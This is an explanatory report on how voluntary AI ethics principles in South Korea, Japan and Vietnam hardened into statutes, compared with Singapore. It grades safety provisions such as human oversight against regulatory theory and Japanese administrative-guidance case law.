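# How voluntary AI rules become law in Singapore, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam, and what survives

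## What counts as a voluntary rule becoming law, and how survival is measured

Governments often introduce voluntary principles or guidelines for a new technology, then pass a statute on the same subject some years later. South Korea, Japan and Vietnam each published non-binding principles for artificial intelligence (AI) and later enacted an AI law. Singapore has kept its general AI rules voluntary and legislated only on narrow matters. It is unclear which safety rules stay as strong when principles become law, which become weaker, and which a company can satisfy with paperwork alone.

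Human oversight is a good provision to start with. On 23 December 2020, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) announced AI ethics standards with three principles and ten requirements. Under the safety requirement in MSIT's *과기정통부, 사람이 중심이 되는 「인공지능(AI) 윤리기준」 마련* (2020), people who develop and use AI should strive to include a function that lets users control a system when obvious errors or harm occur. The ministry called the standards a moral and self-regulatory norm rather than binding law.

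Korea's AI statute took effect five years later. Article 34(1) lists measures that a company "shall implement" when it provides high-impact AI. This category covers AI that is used in listed fields, including hiring, lending, medical devices and nuclear facilities, and has serious effects on life, safety or basic rights. One of the measures is to "assign human management and oversight of high-impact AI", as translated in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026).

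The statute replaced "strive" with "shall", but Article 34 covers only the listed fields, while the 2020 standards covered every AI system. The statute also has the company assign the overseers, whereas the standards gave control to the user. Whether the provision "survived" depends on which of these changes one counts.

### Soft law, hardening and the layers of a statute

Soft law is the usual name for principles, guidelines or codes that a government issues or endorses but cannot enforce in court. A soft-law provision hardens when all or part of it becomes binding. The source text of a statutory provision is the voluntary document it came from.

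Voluntary rules can continue alongside the law that makes some of them binding. In August 2026, seven months after South Korea's AI statute took effect, the government issued new principles under Article 27 of that statute. The principles, *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), apply to AI in every field, state that they have no legal force, and ask developers and users to "strive" to make human intervention possible where necessary. So for systems outside the high-impact list, human oversight has roughly the same status as it did in 2020. In The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026), experts judged the new principles closer to a declaration of values than to enforceable rules.

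Korea's statute is a basic act, which sets aims and institutions and leaves much of the detail to later rules. It is also called the "AI Framework Act" in English. Korean translation guidelines prefer "framework act" for the term that literally means "basic act", according to a translator's note in *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Japan's statute isn't titled a basic act but has much the same structure, with principles, a national plan and a headquarters under the Cabinet.

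Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a law firm's account of the drafts that MSIT released in September 2025, lists the layers of rules in order: act, enforcement decree, ministerial notices and guidelines. Guidelines are not binding. A delegated rule is a binding decree or notice that the executive issues under a statute, but not every text called a "notice" is binding. Under Article 32, which covers AI systems trained with very large amounts of computation, the minister fixes by notice how companies must carry out their safety duties. Under Article 34, the minister also publishes the details by notice, but then "may recommend that AI business operators comply with them".

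These lower layers can change what a statute does. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University who has pressed for amendments to the act, argues that MSIT turned a law for people affected by AI into one for AI's users through rulemaking alone. Even if that criticism is wrong, the text the legislature passed is only part of the law a company has to follow.

A duty to endeavour falls between a duty and a recommendation. It is a statutory duty to make efforts towards a result, usually with no penalty for failing to reach it. Under Article 35 of the Korean act, a company offering products that use high-impact AI "shall endeavor" to assess their effect on fundamental rights in advance, wording that is hardly stronger than the "strive" of 2020. Such a duty can still influence companies. The same article requires state agencies to give priority consideration to products that have been assessed,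 so a supplier who wants government contracts has a reason to do an assessment.

Japan uses the same device to promote adoption rather than safety. Under Article 7 of Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025), businesses are to endeavour to become more efficient and create new industries through active use of AI. They also "must cooperate" with government measures. The government addresses safety mainly through guidelines, which it must draw up under Article 13, and through the guidance and advice it gives companies under Article 16. Lawyers call this kind of steering administrative guidance, meaning a request or recommendation by an agency that the recipient may legally refuse. The act has no penalties and no clause on human oversight.

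### Three enactments and one comparison

| Country | General AI statute | Passed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | 26 December 2024 | 22 January 2026 |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | 28 May 2025 | 4 June 2025; chapters on the AI plan and headquarters up to three months later |
| Vietnam | Law on Artificial Intelligence | 10 December 2025 | 1 March 2026 |
| Singapore | None | – | – |

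The Korean and Vietnamese dates come from Park, and the Japanese dates come from Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization*. Some English accounts date the Korean act to January 2025, when the government promulgated it.

Japan, South Korea and Vietnam are therefore the three enactments, and Singapore is the comparison. Counting Japan as an enactment is open to some dispute. Park groups jurisdictions by how their rules work, putting Japan with Singapore, Britain and the United States, which avoid a uniform AI regime, and Korea and Vietnam with the European Union. This report uses a plainer test, whether a legislature passed a general AI statute, which puts Japan with Korea and Vietnam. Japan is included even though its statute imposes weak duties, because that weakness is a finding about how far voluntary rules hardened into law.

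Singapore is a useful contrast because its 2023 national AI strategy, which Park quotes, calls for interventions adapted to particular sectors and uses. If companies there test their systems and report failures about as much as companies under a statute do, the statute has probably added little.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Saying that a provision kept its force requires some way to grade it before and after. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, worked one out for international agreements. The five authors (Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane, Andrew Moravcsik, Anne-Marie Slaughter and Duncan Snidal) grade a rule on three properties:

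- Obligation: does the rule legally bind those it addresses?
- Precision: does it define without ambiguity what they must do?
- Delegation: does a third party, such as a court or an agency, have authority to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes about it?

Each is a matter of degree. The paper ranks obligation from strongest to weakest, starting with unconditional duties, followed by duties with conditions and escape clauses, hortatory duties (such as a treaty article under which states need only "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies), recommendations and guidelines, and texts that expressly deny any intent to bind. The Korean act alone has provisions at several of these levels, with "shall implement" in Article 34(1), "shall endeavor" in Article 35 and "may recommend" in Article 34(2).

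The three properties can change independently. The 1985 Vienna convention on the ozone layer bound its parties but committed them to little that was specific. Two years later the Montreal Protocol added exact rules, which hardened the regime considerably, though it was already binding. A vague rule can also be strong if somebody has authority to interpret it. The Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute, prohibits conspiracies "in restraint of trade" with little further detail, and courts have spent more than a century working out what that means. Abbott and colleagues observe that much international law has no such authority, so those it is supposed to govern interpret it themselves.

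Applying the scale to national law rather than treaties requires two adjustments. First, Abbott and colleagues call a rule "soft" if it is weak on any of the three properties, even when it binds, so a vague statute can be soft in their sense without being soft law. Second, courts ordinarily enforce national statutes, so for delegation it is more informative to ask whether a named body can demand information, punish, or issue a corrective order, which is an agency's binding order to stop or repair a breach.

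The scale deliberately leaves out how demanding a rule is and whether anyone obeys it, because a definition that included compliance would make it impossible to ask whether legal form improves compliance. A precise rule is also not necessarily a strict one. If drivers normally do 50 miles an hour and take "drive slowly" to mean ten miles an hour less than usual, the vague instruction slows them to 40, while an exact limit of 55 does nothing.

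The omission matters a great deal for AI rules because of box-ticking, which means meeting a duty with a document or label that requires no change in the system or its use. A rule that a company must publish the name of a responsible manager can be binding, exact and easy for an agency to check, and so score well on all three properties, without changing the AI system. Such duties may even be the most likely to score well, since a document is easier to specify and inspect than a safe design. Each provision therefore needs a separate test, after the grading, of whether paperwork alone would satisfy it.

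### Eight provisions and five outcomes

A safety provision is a rule meant to reduce harm from an AI system. Eight kinds are worth tracing from the voluntary texts into the statutes:

- risk assessment and mitigation: working out what harm a system could do, and reducing it
- testing before release: trials of the system before anyone relies on it
- human oversight: people who can watch, correct or stop the system
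- labelling and disclosure: telling people that they are dealing with AI or with content it produced
- incident reporting: notifying an authority when a system causes serious harm or fails dangerously
- outside evaluation: assessment by someone other than the company that built or sells the system
- record-keeping: documents that allow a later check on what the company did
- redress: a route by which people who suffer harm can get a correction or compensation

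Some of these overlap in practice (a test produces records, and a record can serve as disclosure), but they are separate here because a legislature can keep one without the other.

Each provision then has one of five outcomes. It may be kept as a duty, as with oversight in Article 34(1), or kept as a duty to endeavour, as with the rights assessment in Article 35. It may have moved to guidelines, meaning that the statute omits it but a non-binding text issued under the statute includes it. It may have been dropped, though this is hard to establish because a government can leave an old voluntary document in place beside the new law. Or it may be newly added. Article 32, for example, requires companies to submit the results of their safety work on what Korea calls high-performance AI to the minister, and nothing in the 2020 standards resembles this requirement. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic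 Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold for high-performance AI as 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOPs) of training computation.

### Grading human oversight in Korea

| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 ethics standards | None; expressly disclaimed | Low | None |
| Article 34(1) of the act | High, for high-impact AI only | Low | High on paper |
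| Details under Article 34(2), as drafted in September 2025 | Recommendation | Fairly high | Ministry writes and recommends them |
| 2026 ethics principles | None; expressly disclaimed | Moderate | None |

Between the first row and the second, obligation rises from the lowest level nearly to the highest, but precision barely changes. "Human management and oversight" could mean an engineer who can stop the system or only a name on an organisation chart, so the law firms paraphrase it differently. Cooley describes a "mechanism for human intervention and supervision". Baker Botts, which had the draft notice, lists rules on when and how people can intervene, means of interruption and rollback, inspection schedules and staff training.

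Those details are what would make the duty bite, and Baker Botts presents them as requirements. Yet on the wording of Article 34(2) they are things the minister may recommend. By Baker Botts' account, what the draft decree itself added on oversight was a named manager with contact details. The exact part that binds is therefore the part a company can meet on paper, and the exact part that would change the system is advice. (The explanatory notes to the 2026 principles are fairly concrete too: suppliers should prepare means for people to check, limit or stop an AI system. The same notes rule out any reading that adds new duties.)

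The ministry might close this gap by using its own recommendations to judge whether a company has complied with Article 34(1). According to Park, it can issue corrective and suspension orders and impose fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000). But the ministry has also adopted a one-year grace period, during which it will investigate only serious cases, such as loss of life or human rights abuses. The Sherman Act's meaning became definite because officials and judges kept applying it, and that process has had little chance to start in Korea.

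This provision is kept as a duty for high-impact AI, with its working details moved to recommendations, and remains soft law for all other AI. Other provisions will also have different outcomes for different systems, so an outcome means little unless the report states which systems it covers.

### Limits of the comparison

There are only three AI laws to compare, and the countries differ in many other ways. In early December 2026, Japan's law had been in force for eighteen months, Korea's for under eleven and Vietnam's for about nine. Their wording can be graded, but there has been little time to observe conduct under them.

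It is harder to show that a statutory provision came from an earlier guideline, because the two can be similar without one deriving from the other. MSIT developed the 2020 standards as a task under the National AI Strategy of December 2019, and Park traces the AI act to the same strategy, which already called for a basic legal framework. The standards and the act may therefore share a source. Some provisions may also have come from abroad. On Park's account, South Korea patterned the act on the EU's AI Act, took the term "high-impact AI" from a Canadian bill that later lapsed, and drew partly on a vetoed Californian bill for the rules on the largest systems. The human oversight requirement in Article 34 might have come from the EU act even if the 2020 standards had never mentioned oversight. Similar wording is therefore not enough to show that a provision came from a voluntary text, but drafting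 records that cite the text could show it.

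## What legal theory predicts about voluntary rules that become statutes

Scholars were debating how voluntary rules become binding long before governments wrote AI guidelines. They developed their theories by studying treaties, chemical plants, coal mines, workplace discrimination and data protection, and the theories conflict. There are only three AI statutes to study, all of them recent, so it helps to know where the theories conflict and therefore which early observations are worth collecting.

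### Soft law as a step towards binding law

Binding rules are hard to negotiate because every party expects to be held responsible for breaking them. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, asked why states, companies and activists so often choose weaker rules. As Shaffer and Pollack (2010) summarise the answer in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, states turn to soft law when there are many parties, when the facts are uncertain, when domestic ratification looks difficult or when the gains would be uneven. Soft rules are easier to agree on and revise, and they can be more ambitious because the parties don't have to worry about enforcement.

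Soft law can make a binding rule easier to adopt. Companies and officials try out a guideline and learn what complying with it involves, which leaves legislators less to disagree about. Abbott and Snidal write that soft law is "sometimes designed as a way station to harder legalization", but is often preferable on its own terms. A provision that stays in guidelines permanently may therefore be better suited to a guideline than to a statute.

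For the eight safety provisions, this account implies that the best understood should become binding first. Duties to label AI-generated content and keep records are easy to describe. Incident reporting needs a definition of an incident, but legislators can otherwise borrow from industries that have done it for decades. It is much harder to specify how much testing before release is enough, or who is competent to carry out an outside evaluation, so those two should stay in guidelines until practice settles. People agree on risk assessment and human oversight in principle but not in detail, which suggests putting a short general duty in the statute and leaving the detailed rules outside it. South Korea treated human oversight this way.

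Redress fits less well. The difficulty there is mostly about who pays, and more experience with guidelines won't remove it.

### Hard law used against soft law

Shaffer and Pollack object that treating voluntary rules as a step toward binding ones assumes the parties want roughly the same thing. When the parties disagree about who should bear the burdens, they may use voluntary rules to undermine binding ones, or the reverse.

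One of their examples is the precautionary principle. Environmental groups promoted it through non-binding texts, including the United Nations' World Charter for Nature in 1982 and the Rio Declaration in 1992. The Rio Declaration stated that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious damage. The principle seemed as if it might become binding customary law. The World Trade Organization (WTO), created in 1995, introduced a binding system for settling trade disputes. When the European Union invoked the principle there to defend its restrictions on hormone-treated meat and genetically modified crops, the United States vigorously opposed it. The WTO panels declined to decide whether the principle was customary law and ruled against the European measures. Shaffer and Pollack think this may have held back the principle's development into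 a binding rule.

The United States has signed more than forty bilateral investment treaties since the early 1980s. They protect investors much more than the soft-law texts on compensation for expropriated property did.

These are international cases. Within a country, parliament can override a ministry's guideline, and a domestic case would be less visible. If a statute requires human oversight in listed fields, a broader guideline remains in place, but a company outside those fields may conclude that the legislature considered its systems and chose not to regulate them. The company may then start to see the guideline as optional, which it always was. Shaffer and Pollack also expect the reverse, where actors who dislike a binding rule promote soft rules to weaken it, and they think this is the most common pattern of all. A domestic equivalent would be a ministry using guidelines to interpret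 a statutory duty narrowly.

So the two accounts make different predictions about systems the statute doesn't cover. After the statute takes effect, voluntary testing and oversight of those systems should continue or improve if soft and hard law complement each other, and decline if they compete.

### The enforcement pyramid

Unlike the previous two accounts, responsive regulation is largely about punishment and how seldom a regulator needs to use it. John Braithwaite began the theory and later developed it with Ian Ayres.

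Braithwaite (1989), in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, observes that executives have both "profit-maximising selves and law-abiding selves". If a regulator relies only on persuasion, executives' profit-maximising selves will exploit it. If it relies mostly on punishment, it loses the goodwill of their law-abiding selves, its inspectors spend their time in court, and it encourages a legalistic focus on simple, visible violations instead of the underlying problem. Braithwaite proposes that regulators cooperate until a company cheats, then get tough, then forgive the company once it reforms.

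The enforcement pyramid turns this into steps. An agency begins with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes. After that it can suspend the company's licence or shut the plant, and finally revoke the licence. Most enforcement stays at the lowest steps because companies know that harsher ones could follow. The steps vary by industry, but an agency needs several. If its only real power is to take a television station off the air, the station knows that the agency can almost never use it.

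Persuasion also loses much of its force when a regulator has no severe sanction to fall back on. Companies that would have complied anyway still do, but the others have little reason to. Japan's AI act, which has no penalties, comes close to this case. South Korea has more sanctions, but they differ greatly in severity. A large developer would hardly notice the maximum fine of about $20,000, while an order to suspend its service would be drastic. By Braithwaite's reasoning, the ministry lacks a credible threat between the two, where it would most need one.

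The 1989 paper's evidence for the pyramid is suggestive at best. Braithwaite and colleagues classified 96 Australian agencies by how they enforced the law and found a group with enormous powers that they rarely used, including the central bank and the broadcasting regulator. Braithwaite called these agencies "Benign Big Guns". The data couldn't show whether they got better results than others. An agency that never punishes anyone may be so feared that it doesn't have to, or it may have given up, and its enforcement record would look the same either way. Any count of fines in South Korea will have the same ambiguity.

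A regulator also can't respond to cheating that it can't see, so it needs incident reporting, record-keeping and outside evaluation to enforce everything else. A statute that made testing and oversight compulsory but left those three in guidelines would weaken all five. Redress also helps enforcement by giving injured people a part in the process. Braithwaite, in *Responsive regulation*, argues that without third parties money will capture and corrupt the regulator. He also proposes "networked escalation" for poorer countries whose governments struggle to escalate against powerful corporations alone. For Vietnam, the extra pressure might come from foreign regulators or large customers.

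### Accepting a mild rule to avoid a strict one

Companies can also restrain themselves before a law exists, to head off regulation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) model this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. The industry first chooses how much to do voluntarily. The public sees this and decides whether to organise and lobby for a law. If it does, both sides lobby and the government sets a requirement. Because campaigning takes money and effort, the public will settle for somewhat less than a law would give it, and the industry can avoid a law by doing that much voluntarily.

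As an invented example, suppose each unit of safety testing is worth $10 million to the public and costs the industry $8 million. If the industry does nothing and the public campaigns, the law will require ten units. The industry then pays $80 million for testing and $15 million for lobbying, or $95 million in all. Suppose also that each unit the industry does voluntarily raises the final total after a campaign by half a unit, because lobbying starts from a higher base. The public campaigns only if the extra testing it would win is worth more than the campaign costs.

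| Cost of a campaign to the public | Voluntary units needed to prevent it | Cost of those units to the industry | Industry's cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $110m | 0 | $0 | Do nothing |
| $60m | 8 | $64m | Self-regulate |
| $30m | 14 | $112m | Fight the campaign, for $95m |

In the middle row, the industry does eight units of testing, and a campaign would raise the total to fourteen. The six extra units are worth $60 million, exactly what the campaign costs, so the public doesn't campaign. It gets testing worth $80 million, whereas if the industry had done none, a campaign would have left the public with $40 million after costs. The industry saves $31 million. Both sides gain, although there is less testing than a law would have required.

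In the bottom row, campaigning is so cheap that the industry would rather fight, and the public ends up with $70 million, less than in the middle row. Maxwell and colleagues derive this result in general form, which is why they question government funding for consumer campaigns.

In the model, voluntary action is assumed to be binding once taken, as when a factory installs cleaner equipment. This assumption fits an AI company's testing policy poorly, because the company can withdraw the policy the following year. If the public accepts eight units and then gets four, the favorable result no longer holds.

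The model also has to be extended to cover AI statutes, because voluntary rules didn't prevent a law in South Korea, Japan or Vietnam. But a mild statute could have the same effect as the eight units, satisfying enough people that a campaign for a strict one isn't worth the trouble. If so, companies would accept cheap duties, such as labels, records and a named overseer, but resist outside evaluation, redress and testing that might delay a release.

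They would have a further reason to resist public incident reporting, because it makes campaigning easier. Maxwell and colleagues draw on an American example, a 1986 law that required factories to report their toxic releases. The government published the figures from 1989. Releases of seventeen otherwise unregulated chemicals fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992, and releases per dollar of output were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. Maxwell and colleagues use membership to measure the threat of regulation, but it may also reflect how much customers and neighbours care. The finding is therefore consistent with the theory but doesn't rule out other explanations.

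In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, relatively modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and government officials less likely to seek stringent environmental rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

A single company may have the opposite interest. Thomas Lyon, who helped develop the model, describes such a case in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Cato Institute, 2003). After new evidence in March 1988 that chlorofluorocarbons damaged the ozone layer, DuPont, the largest producer, volunteered to stop making them by 1999. Two years later governments agreed to phase them out completely. DuPont gained the most because it led the market in substitutes. An AI company that already pays for extensive testing might likewise welcome a law that makes its competitors do the same, and an expensive provision would then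 become binding.

Lyon also observes that industries tend to regulate themselves when they face a serious threat of regulation, whereas American government agencies tend to set up voluntary programmes when there is no such threat, because opposition has already blocked anything stronger. South Korea's 2020 standards came from a ministry, so their existence is not evidence that companies feared a law.

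### Legal endogeneity

A provision can enter the statute at full strength and still achieve little. The sociologist Lauren Edelman wanted to know why so much workplace inequality remained in the United States fifty years after the Civil Rights Act. Her theory, legal endogeneity, is that the organisations a law governs come to determine what the law means. Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, sets out the process in six steps:

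1. The legislature passes a vague duty. The Civil Rights Act banned discrimination without defining it.
2. Lawyers and personnel managers interpret the duty for their employer, mostly as a risk of lawsuits.
3. The company builds visible structures, such as a policy, a training course, a complaints procedure and a diversity officer.
4. These structures become the place where the duty is applied. An employee with a complaint goes to a company officer, who has the company's priorities in mind.
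5. The company uses the structures to resist claims, and disputes turn on its procedures rather than on what happened to the employee.
6. Judges begin to mention the structures, then treat them as evidence, and finally accept their mere presence as compliance.

*The endogeneity of legal regulation*, a study of grievance procedures, describes how structures that began as "gestures of compliance" became sensible to adopt once courts gave credit for them. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

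The sixth step has the best evidence. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures. They deferred most when plaintiffs had little clout and when the case turned on features of the organisation they couldn't observe.

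That last finding gives a way to rank the AI provisions by how exposed they are to box-ticking. Human oversight and risk assessment are the most exposed, because it is much harder for an outsider to tell whether an overseer would really stop a system, or whether a risk assessment changed its design, than to notice a missing label. The manager's name and contact details in South Korea's draft decree are a clear example of step three. Step six, though, requires somebody who rules on compliance. Japan's act gives companies little to defend themselves against, so the theory, oddly, implies less defensive paperwork there than in South Korea.

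More precise drafting may not help. Waldman interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at companies that sell compliance software, and found that vague ideas such as "privacy by design" left companies to decide what they meant, while many clear rules were so procedural that software could produce the compliance records. A company's written statements can also be wrong. *Digital Markets and Hidden Noncompliance*, which examined more than 2,500 apps in the Spanish Google Play store, found that stated privacy policies diverged from the apps' actual transfers of data abroad.

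### When vague duties work

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan also studied privacy officers, but reached far more hopeful conclusions. *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* draws on interviews with American chief privacy officers whom their peers regarded as leaders. American privacy law was weak and patchy on paper, yet attention had begun to shift from notices and consent forms towards preventing uses of data that would violate customers' expectations. *Privacy in Europe* (Bamberger and Mulligan 2013) extends the interviews to Germany, Spain and France. Their later book, *Privacy on the Ground*, concludes that privacy management was strongest in Germany and the United States, where the rules were more ambiguous. Companies in rule-bound France and Spain tended to focus on compliance processes.

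The argument is that a company can give a precise checklist to a clerk, but a vague duty requires judgement, so the company has to employ an expert with enough authority to influence products. In the United States, privacy officers had help from an active regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, and from privacy advocates, the press and state laws that forced companies to disclose data breaches.

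Interviews with acknowledged leaders tend to show an industry at its best, and four countries differ in many ways besides the precision of their rules. Waldman also found that engineers often had a narrower idea of privacy than senior privacy officers did and made privacy decisions case by case, though both accounts could be true of the same company.

Bamberger and Mulligan agree with Edelman that a vague duty lets people inside the company decide what it means. Its effect then depends on whether those people have real authority and whether anyone outside is watching. South Korea's human oversight duty is vague, and on either account it is most likely to have little practical effect during the grace period, when the ministry investigates little. If the ministry later starts asking what overseers have actually done, Bamberger and Mulligan would expect the duty to gain substance, while Edelman's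 theory suggests that the ministry will accept the name of the manager responsible and ask nothing further.

### Hardening and softening outside the statute

Tsugihiro Okada and Fumiya Igarashi of the law firm Baker McKenzie argue that "soft law" can be a misleading label for Japan's AI guidelines, because ignoring them may cost a company money. They suggest that "semi-hard law" may be a better term. Their example is the agriculture ministry's guidelines on contracts for AI and data. When farmers or cooperatives use a subsidy to adopt smart farming equipment, the service contract has to follow these guidelines.

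The mechanism is real, but the example is narrow. The guidelines protect farmers' know-how rather than safety, and they become compulsory only when there is a subsidy. Okada and Igarashi describe no such condition for Japan's general AI Guidelines for Business. Still, the example suggests that a country without fines could put the loss of public money at the top of its pyramid, since a company that wants the money will respond to the threat of losing it. If Japanese agencies wrote testing or incident reporting into their contracts, those provisions might bind suppliers more tightly than a statutory duty to endeavour would.

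Park complains that the Korean ministry narrowed the act through rulemaking, which would be a move in the opposite direction. Legal endogeneity does not easily explain such narrowing, because it describes companies building their structures first and officials accepting them afterwards, and the ministry published its draft rules four months before the act took effect. If Park is right, the narrowing looks more like what Shaffer and Pollack describe, or like pre-emption if companies pressed for it. Submissions to the ministry's consultation would help show whether they did.

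### Where the predictions conflict

The wording of the statutes can resolve only some of the conflicts between these theories. The way-station account and the pre-emption account both predict that labelling and record-keeping will become binding before testing and outside evaluation, the first because they are better understood and the second because they are cheaper. Incident reporting is a better test. The way-station account predicts that it will become binding early because it is familiar from other industries, while the pre-emption account predicts that it will come later because companies don't want it. Resolving the remaining conflicts requires evidence about conduct or about how the law changes over time.

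| Question | One prediction | Rival prediction | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to voluntary practice outside the statute's scope? | It continues or improves (Abbott and Snidal) | It declines (extending Shaffer and Pollack) | Testing and oversight of Korean systems outside the high-impact list, before and after January 2026 |
| Why do testing and outside evaluation stay in guidelines? | Nobody yet knows what to require (Abbott and Snidal) | Companies accepted a mild law to avoid a strict one (extending Maxwell and colleagues) | Whether binding duties follow agreement on methods, or an accident or public campaign |
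| Can a provision without penalties change conduct? | Only at companies that would have complied anyway (Braithwaite) | Yes, if public money depends on it (Baker McKenzie) | Japanese companies that rely on subsidies or public contracts, compared with those that don't |
| What becomes of a vague duty such as human oversight? | Paperwork that officials accept (Edelman and colleagues; Waldman) | Real authority for specialists, given an active regulator (Bamberger and Mulligan) | Whether overseers have stopped or changed systems, and whether the agency asks |

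## Administrative guidance in Japan and Korea before and after it was put into law

Japan and South Korea passed laws on administrative guidance in the 1990s, long before either had a policy on AI. Companies were legally free to refuse this guidance but had often found it very hard to do so in practice. The laws regulated how officials may make their requests, but kept compliance voluntary.

### How a request comes to bind

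A request gains force when the agency behind it also controls something the recipient needs, such as a licence, a subsidy or an import quota. The official doesn't have to threaten a company that will need the same ministry's approval next year, because the company can work out for itself what might happen if it refuses. If its competitors have already agreed, it will be refusing alone, and the agency may be able to publish its name. Once the company gives in, it has little to challenge in court, because the agency never formally ordered it to do anything.

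The best-known post-war example comes from the steel industry. In 1965, during a recession, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) asked the large steelmakers to cut production. Sumitomo Metal Industries refused. MITI couldn't order it to produce less steel, so it used its control over imports and threatened to restrict the company's supply of coking coal. Sumitomo gave way, as Chalmers Johnson recounts in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982).

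Administrative guidance could also weaken a binding law. According to *Fair Trade Commission vs. MITI*, after the American occupation ended in 1952, Japan came to legalise or tolerate cartels through amendments to the Antimonopoly Law, statutes that bypassed it, and administrative guidance. A company in a cartel could then say it was only doing what the ministry wanted.

### The oil cartel rulings

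Oil companies tried that defence after prosecutors charged them with fixing prices and restricting output in the early 1970s. MITI had expected companies to clear price rises with it in advance and had long involved itself in how the industry divided production. In 1980 the Tokyo High Court acquitted the defendants in the output case. It considered the restrictions unlawful, but accepted that MITI's involvement had led the defendants to believe they were lawful. The court convicted the defendants in the price case, and the Supreme Court upheld most of the convictions in February 1984.

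The 1984 judgment still allowed a ministry to guide prices without specific statutory authority if circumstances required it, its methods were socially acceptable, and the guidance did not in substance conflict with the ultimate purpose of the Antimonopoly Law. A company that cooperated with such guidance might escape liability for what appeared to be a breach. The oil companies' defence failed because they had agreed on the price increases among themselves, which the guidance had not required.

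In two damages suits brought by consumers, the courts accepted that the companies had formed a cartel but awarded nothing, because OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, might have caused the price rises instead. Multinational Monitor (1981) reported that 98 members of a housewives' federation were appealing, while 343 Tokyo consumers had settled for a donation and part of their legal fees. Guidance is an arrangement between an agency and a company, and outsiders who lose money because of it may have trouble proving how much they lost.

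### Shinagawa: how long an agency may wait

The next Supreme Court case concerned a block of flats. In October 1972 a company applied to Tokyo for building confirmation, the certificate a builder needs before starting work. Neighbours objected that the block, with nine storeys above ground, would take their sunlight and create wind. Tokyo's officials advised the company to settle with the neighbours. The building official finished checking the plans on 26 December and found that they met the regulations, but withheld the certificate while the talks went on.

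The company met the neighbours more than ten times. Then, in February 1973, Tokyo announced new height limits that would apply from 19 April, and said it would not confirm any plans until the builder had settled with the neighbours. The company risked having to redesign the whole building. On 1 March it asked a review board to order the official to act, but it also kept negotiating, and on 30 March it agreed to pay the neighbours. It received its certificate on 2 April and sued for the cost of the delay.

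In a July 1985 judgment, available on the Courts of Japan website, the Supreme Court held that a building official has basically no discretion to refuse plans that meet the regulations, but may wait for a reasonable time while the builder cooperates voluntarily with guidance. Once the builder has sincerely and clearly refused to keep cooperating, further delay is unlawful, unless the refusal would offend socially accepted ideas of justice. The court treated the request to the review board as a clear refusal, so Tokyo owed damages for the 32 days of delay from 1 March, but not for the previous 65 days it had held the finished file.

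Both parts of this test have critics. Hidetake Sato and Koji Fujii, in *Developments in 1985-1986*, welcome the limit but object that the exception rests on a "hazy concept of social justice". The Japanese legal scholar Yamamoto goes further in *行政指導の違法性に関する一考察*, arguing that withholding a certificate the law requires is unlawful from the start, even if the builder is still talking to the neighbours.

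A formal refusal is much easier to challenge in court than a failure to answer. Sato and Fujii also describe a Kyoto taxi company, MK, that applied in 1982 to cut its fares by 12.66 per cent. The transport ministry's policy was "the same fare in the same area", so its local office rejected the application. In January 1985 the Osaka District Court ruled the rejection unlawful, because the statute allowed different fares in the same area and the office had not properly examined MK's case. MK had a formal decision that a court could set aside, while the Shinagawa builder had faced only a delay in getting an answer, which was over by the time it sued.

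### Musashino: a donation that nobody could refuse

The city of Musashino, in Tokyo, had a more elaborate system. From about 1969 developers were putting up apartment blocks faster than the city could provide schools and nurseries. In October 1971 it issued a guideline, with no basis in statute, that asked developers of 15 or more homes to contribute to the cost of schools. For projects of up to 113 homes, the contribution was ¥544,000 per home. Yamamoto sets out the procedure:

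1. The developer discussed the project with the city, then submitted its plans together with a form offering to make the donation.
2. A city board checked the plans against the guideline, and the mayor issued an approval.
3. The developer paid within 20 days.
4. Tokyo's building officials, at the city's request, steered developers to the city before accepting their applications, and developers attached the mayor's approval.

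The city also warned in the guideline that it might withhold water and sewerage from anyone who did not follow it. Developers who couldn't comply generally gave up on building. The city never reduced a contribution or let anyone pay late.

One construction company refused to comply and started a block in 1975 without the city's approval. The city refused to connect a water meter for the works. In December a court ordered the city to supply water, and less than two weeks later the two sides settled. The city supplied the water, and the company paid ¥3.5 million to the neighbours and donated to the city the amount of the contribution it had refused to pay. In 1977 the company tried again with another block. The city again refused water, this time to the residents as well as the works, and prosecutors charged the mayor under the Water Supply Act, which forbids a supplier to refuse a customer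 without good reason.

The mayor's lawyers argued that returning the application forms was only a pause while guidance continued, not a refusal. The appeal court upheld the conviction in a ruling available on the Courts of Japan website, and the Supreme Court let the conviction stand in 1989.

The civil case came from an owner who planned a three-storey rental block in 1977 and was already providing land for a road and a park under the guideline. When he asked the city to reduce the school contribution, officials told him there was no precedent. He paid ¥15,232,000 and later sued to get it back. Two courts rejected his claim, the second partly because he had never objected very strongly.

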